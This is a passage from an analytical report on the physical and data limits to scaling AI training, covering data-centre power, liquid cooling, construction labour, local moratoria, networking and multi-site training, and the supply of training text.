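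Rui Ma, who runs a media company covering Chinese technology, found on a 2025 visit to China's AI centres that people there considered energy a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). Yet almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Plentiful power has not made up for China's difficulty in getting advanced chips, which US export controls restrict. The same controls prevent American companies from solving their own power problem by moving chips to Chinese sites. Gulf states, however, are offering energy and capital, and Patel sees fast construction in Malaysia, Indonesia, India and Australia.

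### Total compute, or where and when it runs

In late 2026, power probably limits where and when chips run more than it limits the number of chips. The makers of chip components, above all memory, are earning the profits from scarcity. Buyers would have little reason to pay so much for memory if they expected the finished chips to sit unused for lack of power. If power were the tighter limit, the price of memory should fall while developers bid up sites with a working power connection. A company can still be short of power, as Microsoft was, while the industry is short of chips.

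Delay has a real cost even so. With sales of AI computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, if every new chip had to wait six months for electricity, the compute in use at any date would be

1 / 2.5^0.5 = 63%

of what it would have been without the wait. It would keep growing at the same rate, because a constant delay only moves the whole curve later. Growth would slow only while the wait was getting longer. Whether queues are lengthening is therefore more informative than how long they are, and the rise in transformer waits is a worse sign than any single postponed building.

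Power could limit the total again by 2030. If chipmakers reached Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year, the chips made in one year would use about 2,200 terawatt-hours annually at full load. That is more than twice what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. Both forecasts could be right only if most of those chips were not made or not used. Engines, fuel cells and flexible demand look sufficient for tens of gigawatts a year, but nobody has yet shown that they can provide 250 gigawatts a year.

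## Cooling and data centre construction

A server turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or drains a short wire, and the current heats the transistor and the wire. Servers store almost no energy, and the signals that leave through their cables carry very little. Servers that draw a gigawatt therefore give off about a gigawatt of heat, which the building has to remove as fast as the chips produce it.

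### Why air was no longer enough

The heat that moving air or water can carry away is

heat removed = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree, about 1.0 kilojoules for air and 4.2 for water. Coolant in Nvidia's Rubin servers enters at up to 45°C and leaves at around 55°C, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's latest trick for cooling its data center hardware is... hot water?*, so ten degrees is a realistic rise. A 130-kilowatt rack, typical of Blackwell systems, then needs:

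- Air: 130 / (1.0 × 10) = 13 kilograms a second, or about 11 cubic metres
- Water: 130 / (4.2 × 10) = 3.1 kilograms a second, or about 3 litres

The table repeats the calculation for other racks, assuming that the air passes through a rack front of 1.2 square metres.

| Rack power | Air per second | Air speed | Water per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kW | 2 m³ | 6 km/h | 0.6 litres |
| 130 kW | 11 m³ | 33 km/h | 3 litres |
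| 227 kW | 19 m³ | 57 km/h | 5 litres |
| 1,000 kW | 83 m³ | 250 km/h | 24 litres |

Cooling a one-megawatt rack with air would require air moving as fast as the winds of a major hurricane. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of air speed, so the fans would use about 450 times as much power as those of a 130-kilowatt rack. Letting the air warm by twenty degrees would halve the required air speed, but the chips would run hotter.

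Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, puts the practical limit of air cooling at 20 to 25 kilowatts per rack for cooling units around the edge of a room and about 50 for units next to the racks. Blackwell racks far exceed both limits. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a reference design from the server maker Supermicro, allows for 227 kilowatts per Rubin rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* described Nvidia's planned Kyber rack as a 600-kilowatt design, and Patel expects it to reach almost a megawatt.

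### From the chip to the outside air

In an air-cooled data centre, server fans blow hot air into the room and indoor units pass that air over pipes of cold water, as SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* describes. Chillers and cooling towers then release the heat outdoors. Liquid cooling replaces the first step with cold plates, metal blocks that sit directly on the chips and carry coolant through narrow internal channels.

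The warm coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit, which passes the heat to the building's separate water loop. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) lists the unit's main parts as a heat exchanger, pumps and filters. The two loops never mix, so the coolant stays clean enough for the cold plates. The Deschutes unit, whose design Google (2026) is sharing with the industry, removes 2,000 kilowatts with 500 gallons (1,900 litres) of coolant a minute. By the formula, the coolant warms by about 15 degrees. One unit could serve fifteen Blackwell racks or only two megawatt racks.

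Liquid cooling also saves space and power. Google fitted 256 of its second-generation, air-cooled AI chips in four racks and 1,024 of its third-generation, liquid-cooled chips in eight, doubling the number per rack. Google (2025) found that the pumps used less than 5% of the power that fans would have needed to remove the same heat. Liquid cooling systems can leak, but Google says its liquid-cooled machines have been available 99.999% of the time since 2020, which is equivalent to about five minutes of downtime a year.

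### Water or electricity

The building still has to get rid of the heat, and evaporating water is often the method that uses the least electricity. Evaporating a litre absorbs about 0.68 kilowatt-hours, so a data centre that removed all its heat this way would use about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. TechRadar reports that Nvidia's newer design saves 2.6 million gallons of water a year per megawatt, or about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a gigawatt site with evaporative cooling would use 2.6 billion gallons a year, slightly more than Amazon withdrew for all its data centres in 2025.

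A dry cooler uses no water. Its fans blow outside air across pipes of warm coolant, as in a car radiator, so it works only while the air is cooler than the coolant. Nvidia therefore wants servers that accept coolant at 45°C, which can still shed heat on a 35°C afternoon. Coolant at 20°C would need a chiller, a large refrigeration machine. In Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the company's head of data centre cooling says some climates might need chillers for 1% of the year. That estimate is for a reference design, and older sites with cooler water will need chillers more often.

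Amazon estimates that chillers need 25 to 35% more electricity than its own method, which uses outside air about 90% of the time and evaporates water only in the hottest hours. Chillers also draw the most power when the grid is most strained. Microsoft has chosen to save water instead, and accepted in *Sustainable by design* (2024) that replacing evaporation with chillers would raise its electricity use. Microsoft now says its new data centre in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, uses about as much water a year as a typical restaurant.

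Operators measure the trade-off between electricity and water use with two ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water the site uses per kilowatt-hour used by that equipment.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| PUE, all US data centres, 2018 | 1.55 |
| PUE, all US data centres, 2024 | 1.45 |
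| PUE, US data centres for AI, 2024 | 1.145 |
| WUE, Amazon, 2025 | 0.12 litres |
| WUE, industry average cited by Amazon | 0.84 litres |
| WUE, Google, 2025 | 1.15 litres |

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated the PUE figures. Its 14.5% overhead for AI sites is lower than the 20 to 30% that Patel adds, partly because the laboratory's figure is an annual average, while a power connection has to meet demand on the hottest day. Google's WUE comes from TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*.

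Water usage effectiveness (WUE) figures are hard to compare. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 review published on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's site, found that seven of the twenty largest operators publish no figure. Some operators count all the water they withdraw, while others count only what evaporates or is otherwise lost. The metric also treats recycled wastewater like drinking water and leaves out the water that power stations use. Amazon funded the review and had the lowest WUE in it, though the researchers kept editorial control.

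Google's total water consumption rose 34% in 2025, to 10.9 billion gallons, while its electricity use rose 37%, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Nearly all of the efficiency gain from newer cooling therefore does not yet show in the company's totals. Water is more a local constraint than a national one. Americans use about 3.3 trillion gallons a year on lawns and gardens, over 1,300 times Amazon's withdrawals, but one large site can strain a small town's supply. The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group, finds that US data centres are spreading into dry and rural areas.

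### Refrigeration as a problem that came back

Before the AI boom, Nicholas Carr wrote in a Rough Type post about refrigeration that cooling had become a problem again in computing because processors had grown hard to cool and the electricity for cooling the air around them had grown expensive.

The first reason applies well to AI cooling, because chip designers packed more power into each rack until a cooling method that had worked for decades stopped working, much as iron ships made magnetic compasses unreliable. The second reason applies poorly. At the 8 cents per kilowatt-hour used earlier, a 14.5% overhead costs an H100's owner about 1.2 cents an hour, less than 1% of the chip's total cost. Eliminating all cooling and conversion losses would let a site run only 14.5% more servers on the same power, which is less than two months' growth at the current rate of chip sales.

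Cooling therefore became a problem again, but it didn't limit the industry's total capacity for long, if at all. Google had used liquid cooling for years before Blackwell made it standard, and pumps and heat exchangers are much easier to make than memory or lithography machines. The reported problem with the next generation of racks is a circuit board, not cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) attributes this claim to SemiAnalysis. Nvidia replied only that its roadmap was intact.

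However, cooling has ruled out some buildings. A new unit from Google Cloud brings liquid cooling to older air-cooled data centres, but it handles about 60 kilowatts per rack, less than half of what a Blackwell rack needs. Owners can spread the chips over more racks, which makes the links between them longer, or keep the building for less demanding machines. Equinix adds that the width of the pipes limits the flow to each loop, so operators have to plan for future racks when they install the pipes. Liquid cooling also needs more plumbing, and plumbers are scarce.

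### Electricians, plumbers and factory-built modules

A data centre building usually takes one to two years to complete, and getting the chips working then takes more time. Patel says that some cloud companies need six months to do this after delivery, and that about 15% of Blackwell chips have to be taken out of service after installation, sometimes only so that someone can plug them back in.

His interviewer estimated that 5,000 people worked at the peak on a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe is building for OpenAI. At that rate, building 20 gigawatts at once would take about 83,000 workers, and 200 gigawatts about 830,000, more than the roughly 800,000 electricians he counted in the United States. The comparison is rough because many of the workers are not electricians, sites do not all reach their peak together, and much of the 200 gigawatts would be in other countries.

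Wages show that the labour shortage is real. In November 2026, electricians in Abilene were moving to sites that paid at least three times as much, according to Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), citing CNBC. The same article cautions against a trade association's popular estimate that the industry needs 349,000 extra workers in 2026, because the figure covers all US construction. Data centres are also drawing workers from other projects, which raises the cost of homes and business premises, according to *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026).

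AI companies can afford to outbid other builders for workers. If a 1.2-gigawatt site worth about $60 billion employed 5,000 workers for two years at $200,000 each a year, their pay would total $2 billion. Doubling their pay would cost another $2 billion, or about two months' rent on the finished site. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" but not the main bottleneck. He expects electricians' wages to double or triple again, and companies to bring in skilled workers from Europe and house them near remote sites. Higher pay can attract existing workers quickly, but training new ones takes years.

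Developers can also move work from the site to factories. Patel describes a two-megawatt block that converts high-voltage current into the form the racks use, preassembled cooling units, and eventually whole rows of servers delivered with power, cooling and network in place. Supermicro's Rubin design, a step towards this, repeats a 5-megawatt unit of 1,152 chips, so about 200 copies would make a gigawatt site. Patel expects factories in Asia to do much of the assembly, which would reduce the need for American labour but increase dependence on Asian suppliers. He also warns that early adopters may face delays while they learn the new methods.

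### Local opposition

Developers can attract electricians with higher pay, but opposition from local governments is harder to overcome. By October 2026 nearly 500 US towns, cities and counties had paused or banned new data centres, according to Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). In July New York became the first state to impose a pause. It lasts up to a year and applies to sites of 50 megawatts or more, according to Jackson and Bernard's *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

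Local pauses on new data centres vary widely in length. Charlotte's council voted unanimously for 150 days, according to Hendersonville Lightning's *Local governments across state are pausing data centers*. Lochbuie, a small town in Colorado, chose five years. In *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too*, its mayor, Jeffrey (2026), argues that one large data centre can use as much water as the whole town. Many officials say they want time to write rules, so some of the pauses will probably end in permits with conditions.

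Better cooling can address local concerns about water. Google designed a data centre in Horndal, Sweden, to use air cooling after residents worried about a nearby lake, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%*. But residents also object to higher power bills and to the effect on their neighbourhoods. Replacing evaporative cooling with chillers saves water but uses more electricity, which may add to the objections about bills. Electricians' unions often support the projects because they bring plenty of work and overtime (Hsu, 2026, *Union electricians welcome data center boom*).

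Five hundred is a small share of the roughly 39,000 county, city and township governments in the United States, but developers are more likely to want sites in the places that have passed a ban. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that most states had at least one local pause but other states were hesitant to copy New York. Developers can still go to places such as rural Texas, but each move takes time because the new site needs its own power connection and workforce.

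Goldman Sachs predicts that only 50 to 60% of planned US data centre capacity will open in the next two years (Martucci, 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*). Many of these plans are speculative, so the forecast is weak evidence that there will be too few buildings for the chips. So far, labour shortages and local bans have mostly delayed or moved projects. They could reduce the total capacity built if chip production sped up or if states with plenty of land and power followed New York in restricting construction.

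## Networks within and between data centres

Developers who cannot get enough power or permission for one very large site could split a training run among several smaller ones, if chips at different sites can exchange results fast enough. Chips in a single building must also exchange results quickly, though over shorter distances, because training proceeds in steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to make to each parameter. They have to combine their gradients before the next step, or they would end up training different models.

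### Four ways to divide the work

The Epoch AI paper *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to split training among chips. Very large runs combine them because this takes less communication than using only one.

| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and part of the batch | Gradients, once per step |
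| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each layer | Partial results, within every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | Results passed from one set of layers to the next |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "experts", parts of a layer that process only some tokens | Tokens sent to the right expert |

Tensor parallelism needs the most high-speed communication, so it works best on the short links within a rack. Pipeline parallelism sends much less data, but the chips holding later layers have to wait for the first results. With 8 stages and a batch cut into 32 portions, simple scheduling leaves chips idle for 7/39 of the time, or about 18%. Data parallelism is the natural choice between distant sites because it needs only one exchange per step.

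### The cost of combining gradients

Under data parallelism, every participant needs the sum of all the gradients. One common method arranges n chips in a ring and cuts the gradient into n pieces. The chips pass the pieces round, each adding its own values, and after n − 1 rounds each chip has the complete total for one piece. Another n − 1 rounds copy the totals to everyone. Each round moves 1/n of the message, so

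time = 2(n − 1)/n × message size / bandwidth

The first term is 1 for two participants and almost 2 for a thousand, so the number of participants has little effect on the time.

Take a model with one trillion parameters and two bytes of gradient for each, or two terabytes in all. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips can send 3.6 terabytes a second to other racks, by the figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. If 500 racks each hold a copy of the model, combining the gradients takes

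2 × (499/500) × 2 / 3.6 = 1.1 seconds

Two sites can each add up their own gradients and then exchange only the totals. On a business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second, that exchange takes 27 minutes. Dedicated fibre is far faster. In October 2026 the cloud company WhiteFiber began selling two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). Its storage supplier, WEKA, gives the link's capacity as 136 terabits a second (*Scaling AI Across Sites*, 2026).

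The table compares these times with how long the arithmetic in one step takes. A batch of 60 million tokens requires about 3.6 × 10^20 operations, which take about 12 seconds on 100,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed.

| Connection | Bandwidth each way | Time to combine | Effect if chips wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 racks in one cluster | 3.6 TB per second per rack | 1.1 seconds | Step takes 9% longer |
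| Two sites, business internet | 1.25 GB per second | 27 minutes | Step takes over 130 times as long |
| Two sites, dedicated fibre | 17 TB per second | 0.12 seconds | Step takes 1% longer |

The last row assumes that the full 136 terabits is available in each direction. In practice, chips can do much of this communication while they calculate, which reduces the delay further.

### Why adding chips eventually stops helping

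Laying more cables adds bandwidth but does not make a signal arrive sooner. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used this delay to calculate the largest possible training run. In their simplified model, each layer requires two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in sequence in the backward pass. Each training step for a model with L layers therefore requires at least 4L operations one after another. If each operation takes at least t seconds, including the network delay, the step takes at least 4Lt seconds, however many chips are used.

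The number of steps depends on the amount of data. Using the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters and batches of b tokens needs 20N/b steps:

shortest possible run = (20N / b) × 4L × t

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and 9 microseconds per operation. Each training step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion steps fit in three months, enough to train a model with 440 trillion parameters. That training run would take about 2 × 10^31 floating-point operations. Beyond that size, extra chips would not shorten the run.

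Efficiency falls much earlier, because dividing the work more finely means each chip does less arithmetic for the data it moves. For H100s, this decline was estimated to start at about 2 × 10^28 operations, 40 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. At 2024 growth rates, developers would have reached that range in about three years.

Batches have since grown, and both limits are very sensitive to batch size. Doubling the batch halves the number of steps, so a run of the same length can train twice as many parameters on twice as much data, which takes four times the compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used batches of up to 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI. Batches 16 times as large as the paper assumed would raise the latency limit about 250-fold. The gain is smaller for DeepSeek-V3 because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, which lowers the limit in the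 same formula.

Beyond a critical size, larger batches hardly improve the gradient. Epoch AI extrapolated from a 2025 study and estimated this size at 1.1 billion tokens for a training run on 2,000 trillion tokens. The estimate is uncertain because such a run would use about 60 times as much data as Llama 4 Behemoth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had already found that faster growth in batch size could raise the efficiency threshold to 3 × 10^33, but they considered this "rather optimistic".

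Developers are doing more reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Machines can write answers independently and need only an occasional copy of the updated model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that this copy can often be two to five training steps out of date. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, the machines writing answers used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

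Reinforcement learning also has a serial limit, because a model writes each answer one token at a time. An answer of 100,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second takes nearly 17 minutes, and adding machines produces more answers but doesn't finish that one much sooner. If every update waited for such an answer, three months would allow only about 7,800 updates. Using slightly outdated copies of the model to generate answers reduces the waiting.

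The 2024 threshold seems to have been too low, given larger batches and more reinforcement learning, but developers publish too little about their biggest runs to confirm this.

### Cables, switches and lasers

Nvidia has also enlarged the group of chips that its fastest links connect, from 8 in a standard H100 server to 72 in a Blackwell rack. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that connecting every H100 at the speed of those links would raise the efficiency threshold about twentyfold. Copper cables can carry signals at these speeds only a few metres, so connections between racks mostly use optical fibre.

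Switches direct the traffic. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 switch chip handles 51.2 terabits a second and costs about $20,000. Some switches can also add gradients together in transit, which roughly halves the data each chip has to receive. A transceiver at each end of a fibre turns electrical signals into light and back.

Transceivers usually plug into the edge of a switch. Co-packaged optics moves the conversion between electrical and optical signals into the same package as the switch chip, so electrical signals travel a shorter distance and use less power. Nvidia and Broadcom were both shipping these switches by July 2026, Broadcom only in small volumes, according to TechNews' *NVIDIA、Broadcom CPO 交換器展開小量出貨，光引擎良率、先進封裝產能成擴產最大瓶頸* (2026). The article, based on TrendForce's research, names the yield of the optical parts and advanced packaging capacity as the main obstacles to expansion. Co-packaged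 optics therefore adds to the demand for advanced packaging, which AI chips also need.

Lasers are scarce too. Many use indium phosphide, a semiconductor that ordinary chip factories do not process. In *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*, James (2026) reported in July that the chief executive of Lumentum, one of the main producers, had warned that supply was about 30% below what customers needed. Lumentum benefits when buyers fear a shortage, but Nvidia's investments support the warning. Nvidia has put $2 billion into each of Lumentum and Coherent, which together hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity.

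In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported that Broadcom had named optical components and printed circuit boards as limits on its supply. A shortage of either can delay finished products even when the chips are ready. Circuit boards had already been in short supply for months. In July, Jing's *Networking demand remains resilient, but component shortages threaten shipment schedules* (2026) described much longer lead times for boards, and in November the Global Electronics Association, an industry body, issued an alert titled *Growing Shortages Across the PCB Supply Chain Threaten the Next Wave* (2026).

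Some circuit board orders now take up to 30 months, according to TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* (2026), about as long as building a fab. HP and Dell are struggling to secure boards for 2027 because AI servers are taking the capacity. This suggests that AI companies are outbidding other customers, as they did for memory, and that the shortage affects PCs before it limits total AI compute. With indium phosphide, AI companies have less capacity to take from other customers, because phone and PC makers use little of the laser capacity that AI networks need.

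### Training with fewer exchanges

The slow link in the earlier example makes ordinary data parallelism hopeless, but sites do not have to exchange gradients at every step. Google researchers introduced a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Each site starts with the same model and trains it alone on its own data, for up to about 500 steps.
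2. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
3. The sites average these changes and apply them to the starting model, with some momentum from earlier rounds.
4. Every site begins the next round from the result.

Exchanging updates once every 100 steps cuts the traffic a hundredfold. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, and uses four bits per value. For the trillion-parameter model, using four bits instead of sixteen reduces each exchange from 2 terabytes to 0.5. The 10-gigabit link can send that in 400 seconds, while 100 steps of training take 1,200 seconds. Even if training paused during each exchange, the run would take only a third longer.

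The data exchanged between sites can be compressed only so far before training suffers. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over long-distance fibre. On a tiny model, using five bits per value raised the final error by 0.4% and using four raised it by 1.8%, and each site could miss 2% of exchanges with little effect. But some bits had to arrive intact. In a language model with 70 million parameters, training failed when the scale factors, each shared by 32 values, had an error rate of one in a million. These simulations are far too small to set requirements for frontier models.

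### When chips fail

DiLoCo can also help inside a large cluster, where a single failed chip may stop all the others. If each chip runs for a year on average between interruptions, a cluster of 150,000 chips is interrupted every three and a half minutes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) modelled the share of a cluster's time that would go to useful work under this deliberately harsh assumption.

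| Chips | Time between interruptions | One group, stops completely | One group, continues without failed chips | Eight independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% |

If chips ran for five years between interruptions, the row for 1.2 million chips would apply to a cluster of about six million. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left failures out of their calculation, so at this scale failures could reduce efficiency before limited bandwidth does.

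In the Google design, the groups train without waiting for one another. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, after a short grace period for slower ones. In a test with two generations of chips, making all eight groups wait for one another gave an average score of about 38 on image tasks, but only 84% of the cluster's time went to useful work. When the program went ahead with as few as one group and no grace period, no time was lost but the score fell to 26. Adding the grace period raised the score to 37, still with no time lost. Mixing generations would let developers keep using older chips while new ones are scarce.

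### The loss in efficiency

Models trained separately at different sites diverge, and averaging their changes loses some of what each has learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss as a trade-off for DiLoCo's reduced communication. From earlier experiments, Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If each further eightfold increase has the same proportional effect, training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

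Google's newer results are better. With no simulated failures, a model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks when its training was split across eight groups, against 70.1 with ordinary training. In the same paper, about twenty times more compute raised the text average by ten points, so losing a third of the compute should lower it by roughly 1.4 points. The gap of 0.3 points suggests a smaller loss of compute, although individual benchmarks varied by a point or two. The largest model in these comparisons had 9 billion parameters, and nobody has published an equally careful test at frontier scale.

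### The largest runs across several sites

Frontier developers have mostly linked their sites with fast private fibre, which lets them keep ordinary training methods. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, according to *multicluster training*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Patel as saying that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres.

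Epoch AI worked out how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites near American power plants with spare capacity. The run would use 5 × 10^28 operations to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Signals would cross the 4,800 kilometres of fibre in only about 24 milliseconds, but each link would have to carry 6,000 terabits a second. At that capacity, exchanging data between the sites would take 220 milliseconds of each five-second training step and add at most five days to a 100-day run.

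That bandwidth is 15 times the figure Microsoft gives for its whole AI network between regions. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 0.1% of the $500 billion that ten gigawatts would cost at Patel's price, so money is not the obstacle. But at 800 gigabits per channel, the network would need more than 300,000 long-distance transceivers, and optical parts are scarce. Sending four bits per value would cut the required bandwidth to about a quarter. The plan also assumes that engineers have already solved communication inside each site, so a run of this size might still hit the efficiency limit there.

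In April 2026 Google reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over cheaper, slower links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have managed (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). The model was small, but links of that speed already exist between many data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get the power, because separate sites mean more permits, more points of failure and more complicated software. The option of training across several sites weakens the case that power will limit the largest runs, even if few companies would choose it if one site could get enough power.

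Smaller groups have trained models over the public internet on computers belonging to many owners. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters, Nous Research's Consilience had 40 billion, and at the end of 2025 Covenant AI was training a model with 72 billion. Covenant AI's network did about 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, a 300th of what the largest data centres could do. Completed runs of this kind had used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4.

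Training runs over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates they would catch up in five or six years, but Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second, enough for a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that internet training could still produce capable open models some way behind the frontier, on computers that governments would find harder to detect or shut down.

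## Training data and tasks that can be graded

Developers first train a model to predict text, most of it from the web, and then improve the model on tasks that a person or a program can score. They can run short of either the text or the tasks.

### How much text a training run needs

In training, each token costs about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with N parameters that reads D tokens therefore takes

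compute = 6 × N × D

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer has to choose between a larger model and more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded from experiments with over 400 models that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use about 3.2 (√10) times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. To test the rule, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and did better on a wide range of tests.

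An earlier rule made text seem much less important. It recommended 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens for ten times the compute, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025). If compute rises a thousandfold, the old rule calls for 6 times as much text and the new one for 32 times.

The table applies the formula at 20 tokens per parameter, the usual reading of the Chinchilla rule, and at 200. The second row shows Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and the last row shows Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run.

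| Training compute (operations) | Parameters, at 20 tokens each | Tokens, at 20 per parameter | Tokens, at 200 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 0.65 trillion | 13 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 5 × 10^26 | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 130 trillion |
| 5 × 10^27 | 6.5 trillion | 130 trillion | 410 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 20 trillion | 410 trillion | 1,300 trillion |

Developers often go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run for customers. Meta's Llama 3 models used about ten times the Chinchilla ratio, according to *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024). With compute fixed, raising the ratio tenfold takes 3.2 times as much text, the same increase as raising compute tenfold with the ratio fixed.

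*More Compute Is What You Need* reports preliminary results suggesting that performance depends mostly on total compute, however a developer divides it between model size and training text. If so, a developer short of text could make up for it by training a larger model. But Chinchilla outperformed Gopher at equal compute, which shows that the division still matters.

### A forecast of when the text would run out

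Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared this demand with the supply of public text written by people. Their 2024 revision starts from the size of Google's index:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes / 4 bytes per token = about 440 trillion tokens

Every input to the calculation is uncertain. A simulation over the inputs' full ranges gave a central estimate of 510 trillion tokens of web text, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues judged that only 10 to 40% of web text was good enough to train on, but that training on it several times could be equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. The middle of those ranges gives a useful stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

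The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The forecast therefore put the median date at 2028 and the range at 2026 to 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained small models on extra text.

As of late 2026, the median date has not yet arrived, and the limited public evidence is consistent with the trend. Epoch AI's figures imply that Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced in 2025, used about 30 trillion tokens, compared with 24 trillion on the trend. If the trend holds, the largest training sets of 2026 would contain nearly 60 trillion tokens, about a seventh of the useful stock, but leading developers seldom publish the size of their training sets. New writing will not keep up with this growth, since Villalobos and colleagues expected the indexed web to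 grow by at most 10% a year.

The forecast covered only human-written text, so it has weaker implications for AI progress than many readers assumed. Villalobos and colleagues expected machine-written text and better use of existing data to support further progress. Models have since improved quickly, while developers have put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, which needs tasks more than new text.

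### Stretching the supply of text

The amount of text needed for training grows only with the square root of compute, so a modest gain in data supports a large gain in compute. If training on the same text repeatedly is as useful as having five times as much text, it supports 25 times the compute, or two years of growth at the recent fivefold annual rate. In the 2023 experiments on which the forecast relies, Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating text and adding computer code could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. Each further repetition helps less, and the 400 trillion tokens already include the gain from repetition.

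Developers can license text that crawlers cannot reach. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the whole web, including its closed parts, holds 3,100 trillion tokens, six times as many as the indexed web. However, much of it is private or of poor quality, and no developer could license it all.

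Developers also pay experts to write problems and example answers, and to rate what models produce. *RL Environments*, an anonymous web page, quotes estimates by the researcher Nathan Lambert that Meta's spending on this stage of training rose from under $1 million for the first LLaMA in 2023 to over $50 million for Llama 3.1. The page counts about 200 staff on the later model. Expert writing is far too expensive to replace web text. If an expert writes 1,000 words an hour for $100, a trillion tokens would cost about $80 billion.

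### When models can learn from their own output

Machine-written text is much cheaper, but a model that learns only from another model's output can get worse. Suppose a program estimates the average and spread of some measurements from 100 samples, generates 100 new samples from its estimates, and repeats the process. Each round loses 1% of the variance on average, because a small sample tends to miss rare values, so after 100 rounds an average of 37% remains.

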